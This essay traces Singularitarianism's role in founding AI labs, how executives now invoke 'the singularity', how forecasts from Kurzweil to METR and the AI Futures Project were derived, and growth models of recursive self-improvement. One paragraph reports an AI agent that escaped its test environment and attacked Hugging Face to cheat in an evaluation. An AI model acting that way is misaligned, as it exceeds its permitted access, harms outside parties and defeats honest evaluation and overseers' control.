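DeepMind would probably have been founded without the Singularitarians, though perhaps later or in a smaller form. Hassabis had wanted to work on AI since he was a teenager and spent a year preparing to approach Thiel. But very few investors would pay for research on general AI in 2010, and if Thiel had turned him down, Hassabis might have spent years in a university laboratory. The Singularitarians mattered most in this short period, when the subject was unfashionable and a little money and one introduction could make a large difference.

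OpenAI is harder to separate from Singularitarianism. Its founders were responding to Google's ownership of DeepMind, so if Singularitarians helped DeepMind get started, they also indirectly helped cause OpenAI. They and their allies had also spread the fear that made Google's lead look dangerous. But personal rivalry would also have pushed Musk towards founding OpenAI, and the success of neural networks gave any rich technologist a commercial reason to start a laboratory in 2015.

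The technology owed less to the movement. AlexNet came from a university, and researchers at Google developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Google had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, before it bought DeepMind. On this evidence, large AI companies would very likely exist today even without the movement. Singularitarianism probably led to some of them being founded a few years earlier, and it gave some of their founders a reason to aim openly at superintelligence while other companies aimed at better products.

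### What company leaders mean by "singularity" now

The word "singularity" has come back into fashion. In June 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He described OpenAI as primarily "a superintelligence research company". According to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, his forecast depends on several feedback loops running together. AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

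In the usual metaphor, nobody can see past an event horizon, but Altman claims to have crossed it and describes what is on the other side. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which belongs to the idea of an intelligence explosion instead. Critics focused more on the word "gentle". *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply on the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, mainly objects that Altman presents a good outcome as the default, when the default is a bad one. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that he describes AI as "all upside" in a post that nearly 600,000 people had read.

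In January 2026 Musk went further and said that "we have entered the singularity". Hassabis was more careful in May, when he ended Google's annual developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he and his colleagues had debated beforehand. A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he had wanted to be authentic and that "singularity", in his interpretation, "means the era that we're in". This doesn't quite fit the metaphor, since someone in the foothills has not reached the mountain. He probably means that the early part of the process has started and the most important part, AGI, is still to come. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that AGI could arrive within four years and society has only a few years to prepare.

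In July, Altman said that the singularity had arrived. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat in an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson whether the incident proved Altman right. Jackson said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent had been pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

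Jackson tests for independence, but neither Good nor Vinge made it part of the definition. A machine that designed its own successors only on command could still start an intelligence explosion. Altman's version, by contrast, is too loose. If the singularity is gradual and daily life seems normal while it happens, almost any new ability can count as a sign of it, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that it had not begun.

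Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the most careful argument that the singularity has begun. In May he published a story about a "positive singularity" in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). In October he told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", and published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence included AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

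This is good evidence that AI has started to do work at the frontier of science. It's less clear that it meets his definition, because it doesn't measure the pace of science as a whole, and he said to expect a general speed-up "in the coming years". He quoted Vinge, but his own definition requires only faster discovery, not the superhuman minds that Vinge thought essential.

People outside the AI companies have started using "singularity" for something more ordinary. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), the main article in a package *Fortune* published in November, begins with Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In August they told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that they had been running the company on that basis. They also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They had seen new sign-ups rise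 by 50% in a year, the largest increase ever, and the number of companies formed through one of their products more than double. Much of this growth seems to come from people using AI agents to run companies alone, and none of it requires a mind more intelligent than a human.

The rest of Fortune's package *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) shows that the subject now extends far beyond Yudkowsky's programme. The package collects six views on whether people can make AI good, whether they should merge with it and whether it could be conscious. Kurzweil still looks forward to merging with machines, which he calls "a way of us expanding who we are". Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, insists that AI is not conscious and must stay that way for humanity to flourish.

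Almost all these leaders are Singularitarians by Kurzweil's definition, since they have thought about what a singularity would mean for their lives. Altman said in July that he had been waiting for it his whole life. Yudkowsky's definition requires working to bring it about, which several of them are plainly doing, with far more money than he ever hoped to raise. In his introduction to the speech, Clark described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

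## How the predicted dates were worked out, and how they have fared

Altman, Musk and Clark announced the singularity by pointing to what AI was already doing. Earlier forecasters had no such AI to point to, so they had to calculate a date. Most of them used roughly the same method:

1. Choose a quantity that has grown steadily for decades, usually how much computing a fixed sum of money buys.
2. Fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve into the future.
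3. Estimate how much computing a human brain does.
4. Find the year in which the curve reaches that estimate.
5. Assume that someone will have the right software by then, or soon after.

### Working out a date

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives all the numbers needed to follow his calculation. His quantity is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after inflation. His curve is:

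calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent comes to −5, so $1,000 bought a little less than one calculation a day. For 2000 it comes to 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second.

Kurzweil assumes that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection does 200 calculations a second. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. A $1,000 computer in 2000 fell short of this by a factor of about 8 million, or 23 doublings. On his curve, the time per doubling shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023, so 23 doublings take nearly 24 years. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as one human brain "around the year 2023" and as much as all human brains together by about 2049.

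The brain estimate is little more than a guess, but Kurzweil says even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. This is roughly true on his curve. If the brain does a thousand times less computing than he thought, the date moves from 2023 to about 2014, and if it does a thousand times more, to about 2032. The shift is small only because the curve is steep. If computing per dollar doubled every two years instead, a thousandfold error would move the date by 20 years in either direction.

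Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a 1992 workshop where experts disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain's power. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons did much more than people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Most accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years.

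Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power more carefully in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starting from the retina, whose job engineers had partly copied. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

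Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is 1/200 of Kurzweil's. On Kurzweil's curve, a $1,000 computer would have reached Moravec's estimate in about 2017. Moravec expected this in about 2030 because he projected a slower fall in prices, and the choice of curve affected the date more than the choice of brain estimate did.

Moravec's dates also slipped, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed only 10^12 operations a second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a computer that fast in about ten years, but nobody funded the effort. By the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer might do it in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s he was predicting a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030.

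Part of the problem was that AI researchers did not get more computing power as it became cheaper. From the 1950s until about 1990, they worked with about a million instructions a second. That much power cost a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands in the 1980s, but laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. To predict how much computing power researchers will have, a forecaster therefore has to guess how much they will spend as well as extend the price trend.

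### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil trusts his curve because he thinks it is one case of a general law, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces better tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He also argues that success attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself rises, and he models this with a simple equation. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the year 2000's rate.

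He offers two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of turning points in history. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The first stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2000 major changes were taking only a few years. The second is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. This growth continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

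The list of turning points is weak evidence. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so the World Wide Web gets its own entry while thousands of years of improvements to stone tools share one. A list made this way would show acceleration even if there had been none. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists made by other people, and found the same pattern. This answers the charge that he picked the milestones to suit himself, but the people who made those lists were looking back from the same period and probably had the same bias.

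The computer chart is better, because anyone can check a machine's speed and price. But Kurzweil chose "famous" machines, and a computer often becomes famous because it is unusually good for its time.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who compiled milestone data that Kurzweil used, objects to extending the curves at all. He argues that natural growth slows down as it approaches a limit, which produces an S-curve instead of an endless exponential. The simplest S-curve is

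size = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the limit, k sets the speed of growth and m is the time at which growth is halfway to the limit. Long before m, this is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Even when growth has reached a tenth of the limit, the exponential is only 11% higher. Nobody could see a gap of 11% on a chart that covers many powers of ten, so Kurzweil's chart cannot rule out a limit quite close ahead.

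Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he thought three-dimensional chips would take over, as new technologies had at least four times before. He also thought computing would not approach its physical limits in this century. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on every replacement arriving on time, and four past cases are not many. Each replacement could also bring a smaller gain than the last, in which case the overall trend would be an S-curve too.

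Hardware prices kept falling for a long time. Grace (2015) found that a billion calculations a second cost about $3, while the line Moravec drew in 1997 implied about $1, a good result for an 18-year forecast. Kurzweil's curve was less accurate. It implied that $1,000 in 2015 would buy about a hundred times as much computing as it would at Grace's price. He had partly allowed for this by assuming that special circuits for brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so his date of 2023 depended on that assumption as well as on the trend.

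A more basic objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain is not intelligent unless it has the right program. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. He believed that researchers were missing theoretical breakthroughs and, according to Moravec, jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, no one could have worked out a date from hardware trends. Vinge took a middle position, expecting so many false starts with the software that hardware would be well ahead of the brain before anyone succeeded.

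Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought copying the brain's design was the most promising way to get the software, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by 2030. He also mentioned that neural networks might learn by reading documents, which is much closer to what happened. Today's leading models are large neural networks that companies train mostly on text, without a detailed scan of anyone's brain.

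The success of these models partly vindicates the people who counted on hardware, because neural networks became far more capable as researchers gave them more computing power. Yudkowsky had expected otherwise, writing in *The Plan to Singularity* that a seed AI would require "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding" and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough.

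### How the dates have fared

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Yudkowsky's target of 2010, with 2005 "being preferable", also passed without a singularity. He had set it as a deadline for building an AI before someone used nanotechnology to destroy humanity, not as the most likely date. He wrote that people could not count on having until 2020, but the nanotechnology he feared still does not exist.

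Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within the next thirty. He would have taken a levelling-off of hardware progress in the early 2000s as a sign that no singularity was coming. Progress did not level off then, and four years remain, until the end of 2030, for his prediction to come true.

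Kurzweil made so many predictions that his record depends heavily on who marks it. In 2010 he marked 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and rated 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong marked predictions from the same book much more harshly, and judged most of those for 2019 to be wrong.

Some predictions in his 2001 essay are easier to judge. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 was the first to do so on the standard speed test, in 2013. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and language models that do this well appeared around the end of that decade. An error of a few years is small for such predictions, but neither event was a singularity.

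Kurzweil's two best-known dates are still ahead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his predictions that AI will match humans at everything they can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He calls the second event the singularity, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He says that growth stays finite and the curve has no break, so his mathematics does not single out 2045. He chose a level of intelligence that seemed large enough to be called a singularity.

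### Measuring what AI can do

Newer forecasts often start from what AI systems can do instead of from the hardware that runs them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, produces the best-known measurements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced its method, timed experts on a range of tasks, many of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they estimated how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model itself might finish in minutes.

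METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a curve, much as Kurzweil did with computers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought it to only about seven hours by November 2026.

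Even some people who work closely with these measurements have had trouble predicting them. Early in 2026, a METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, public models would go from 27 hours to 100 by about June 2027. However, the guess was about a somewhat different set of tasks, and the staff member doubted that METR would be able to measure horizons that long.

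The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people who failed them. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

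The same proportional increase in time horizon also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look faster than it was. The objection is weaker for progress since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

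The more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

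In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between the horizons that people had extrapolated from general capability scores and figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it equals about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. An error in Kurzweil's brain estimate would matter little for the same reason. But Naam also says that the gap is widening, which would be much more damaging because progress on real work would then be slower. His OpenAI comparison covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a period to be sure.

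### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's method doesn't require estimating the brain's computing power or assuming that software will follow hardware. But nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be before it can replace a human researcher. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had used METR's horizons to forecast when AI would automate programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough, and said that people disagreed strongly about whether the trend should speed up.

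They came to prefer a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and programmers are three times as fast as they would be without AI.

The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier throughout 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave even odds that a more advanced system, a "superhuman AI researcher", would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best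 human researchers without AI.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

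They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' "research taste", roughly their judgement about which research to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. They also ran their full computer model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

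The February date deserves the least trust. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much. Discarding the simulations that didn't match the evidence does not fix the model, and the rest may have matched it for the wrong reasons. The authors said they had reached no strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. The simpler methods avoid this problem and agree fairly well, but several rely on information from the same company.

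These forecasts also differ in how easily someone could show that they were wrong:

| Source | What it tracks | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Computing per dollar, compared with the brain | People can still do things at the end of 2029 that no AI can |
| METR | Length of tasks that AI can complete | METR sets no date for a singularity, but its current trend would fail if public models were still far below 270 hours in November 2027 |
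| AI Futures Project | How much AI speeds up AI research | AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules they agreed in advance. The bet is narrower than his full prediction for that year. He has no such test for his 2045 prediction of a billionfold increase in intelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure that.

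The AI Futures Project chose a date close enough that its forecasters could be embarrassed if it proves wrong, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether they were right. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher for months before announcing it. If development slows, people will also have to work out whether companies chose to slow it or ran into difficulties.

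## The mathematics of self-improving AI

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Theorists have modelled this feedback loop since at least the 1980s, and the simplest version needs only arithmetic. Suppose AI programs take over the job of making computers faster and need two years to double their speed. The programs then move to the new computers, think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

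2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. The infinitely many doublings still to come must all fit into that time.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this example to summarise a model by the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The original is more careful, because human computer scientists keep working and somebody has to pay for the machines. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research. Once AI has doubled the size of the research community, the cost halves every two years. In his equations, c is the size of the community (1 means humans alone), x is how much computing a dollar buys and R is yearly spending on AI researchers:

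dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, the community grows by as much computing as the money buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is less than five years if each year's budget could buy a second research community at the starting price, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21 with a hundredth.

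Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid. In the 11-year case, he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

### The growth exponent

Most later models use a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent r determines how strongly that capability feeds back into its own growth.

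Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. But the next doubling requires twice as much improvement (from 2 to 4, for example, instead of from 1 to 2). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when A starts at 1, k is 1 and t is in years.

| r | Type of growth | A at time t | Time for each doubling | A after 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
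| 0 | Linear | 1 + t | Twice as long as the last | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times as long | 2.24 |
| 1 | Exponential | e^t | The same | 2.69 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t) | Half as long | 100 |

When r is 2, the doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, which add up to one year. Whenever r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them take a finite time. When r is 1 or less, the doublings never get shorter, so infinitely many of them take forever.

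It surprised Hans Moravec that merely raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then solved the equation for every exponent in between. If r = (n + 1)/n, the solution is

A = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 gives infinity after ten years, and 1.01 gives it after a hundred. After one year, the curve for 1.01 is only half a per cent above an ordinary exponential. Nobody can measure AI's capability that precisely, so two curves that look the same for years can have completely different endings.

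Moravec had also tried to derive the exponent, r, in an earlier paper, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², and r is 2. He admitted that his assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

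Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, also objected, expecting diminishing returns from research and "friction" as more computers and people tried to coordinate. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a reply to him on the list, treated it as a more serious problem that such exercises try to "reinvent fifty years of economic research" into growth.

### AI as the research workforce

The economist Charles Jones had already put both of Finney's drags into an equation in 1995:

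dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.5, progress is 41% faster. The exponent β accounts for the fishing-out effect, in which ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. If β is 0.5 and technology doubles, its percentage growth rate with the same researchers falls to 71% of what it was.

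With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to population growth.

AI changes the equation because better technology can then supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, C. The total amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

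dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and can serve as k. The growth exponent is then

r = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so an explosion requires the extra AI researchers to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through both outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

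In the first case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two AIs write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, and ten doublings take about 19 years. In the second case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. The first ten take about 7.5 months in total, and infinitely many would take 8 months.

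No AI in this example duplicates another's work, so λ is 1. In the first case β is 1.58 and r is 0.42, while in the second β is 0.58 and r is 1.42. If the AIs in the second case duplicated some of each other's work and λ fell to 0.5, the growth exponent would drop to 0.92. Each doubling would then take 6% longer than the last and there would be no explosion, whereas a model that ignored duplication would predict infinite growth within the year.

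Solomonoff suspected that AI might avoid this problem. He thought "two experts in the same head" were better than two sharing a room, because the parts of a single large machine could exchange ideas in full detail, while people have to put theirs into words. If he was right, λ could even be greater than 1.

Eth and Davidson use r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, which is λ/β in Jones's symbols. It is 0.63 in their first case and 1.71 in their second. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether there is an explosion, but confusing them gives the wrong speed. Mistaking 1.71 for the growth exponent, for example, would lead someone to expect infinity after about 5 months instead of 8.

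Davidson and Tom Houlden extended the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They added a limit on how good software can get and assumed that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 2 and the limit is ten doublings away, progress speeds up for roughly the first five doublings and then slows down. Software improves about a thousandfold rather than infinitely.

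Research also needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition stays the same if enough AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. If it can't, the fixed supply of computing power limits how much research AIs can do, however many there are. Then λ no longer helps, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

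A similar limit might apply to researchers. In Jones's equation, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can plan the next. He adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as people or AIs find better ways to divide the work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, growth remains exponential, though perhaps at a higher rate.

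Other feedback loops could make an explosion easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field helps research in another and how economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth reached a mathematical singularity within six years.

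### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity. Ord shows in his paper, published in August 2026, that this is a quirk of the equation. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. Growth is faster than exponential, because the percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising. But the solution is

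A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

which is finite at every time. Starting from 2, A passes 6 after one year, 167 after two and a million after three. It would have reached infinity in only six months under dA/dt = A².

The difference is in how long it takes to climb. Under A log A, it always takes about 0.69 years to square A, whether from 10 to 100 or from a million to a trillion. Getting to infinity would require infinitely many squarings, so it would take forever. Ord's general test adds up the time needed for each small gain in A. If the speed of growth is f(A), the time to reach infinity is

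t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

and there is a singularity only if this total is finite, provided that growth never stops on the way. A log A fails the test by very little. Moravec had found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back.

Ord gives one way this equation could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. Each researcher's contribution might then be proportional to log A, so their combined contribution would be proportional to A log A.

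After working this out, Ord discovered that Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, had made the same argument in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely. He preferred A log A to exponents above 1 because it avoided infinity, and he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". His curve for computing per dollar has the same shape as growth under A log A.

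### Generation time

All these equations assume that AI improves continuously and that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to finish building a better system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one full round of AI improving AI the "generation time", and he thinks earlier models neglected it.

Take dA/dt = A² again. Starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose the improvement arrives only once a year, so that A grows by A² at the end of each year:

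1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806

The next value is more than three million, but every value is finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Shorter rounds don't change this unless they keep getting shorter. With monthly rounds that each add A²/12, A is only about 6.9 after a year and nearly six million six months later.

Doubling times, which forecasters often look at, can be misleading here. A doubles every 2.2 months on average between 42 and 1,806, although each round still takes a year. The doubling time shrinks towards zero as the sequence continues, but there is no singularity.

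Ord's singularity theorem covers the case in which the rounds do get shorter. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, A reaches infinity at a finite time if and only if both of these are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet it because they add up to two years. Times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit, though very slowly.

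Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord compares two processes, of which only the second reaches infinity. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds just 1/n to A.

The theorem is a good test of whether a model has a singularity, but a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, the first process turns A into a 620-digit number in 25 months. The second takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and after a million rounds it has added only about 14 to A.

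Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print computer chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same. He therefore thinks that if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will most likely still fall short of a true singularity.

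### Why a model that breaks down can still matter

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI's capability will become infinite. But an equation that wrongly predicts infinity can still be accurate for most of the years before it. Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, that the first takes 12 months to develop and that each takes 10% less time than the one before. The generation times add up to 120 months, so the equation predicts infinite capability after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the equation is still exactly right for the first 24 generations, which take a little over nine years and make AI almost 17 million times as capable. After that, capability doubles every month, so it doubles only nine more times by the end of the tenth year.

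Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. Capability would grow exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, before levelling off in an S-curve. The limit might be the best possible intelligence, or it could come much earlier because of a shortage of training data or a weakness in the AI that started the process.

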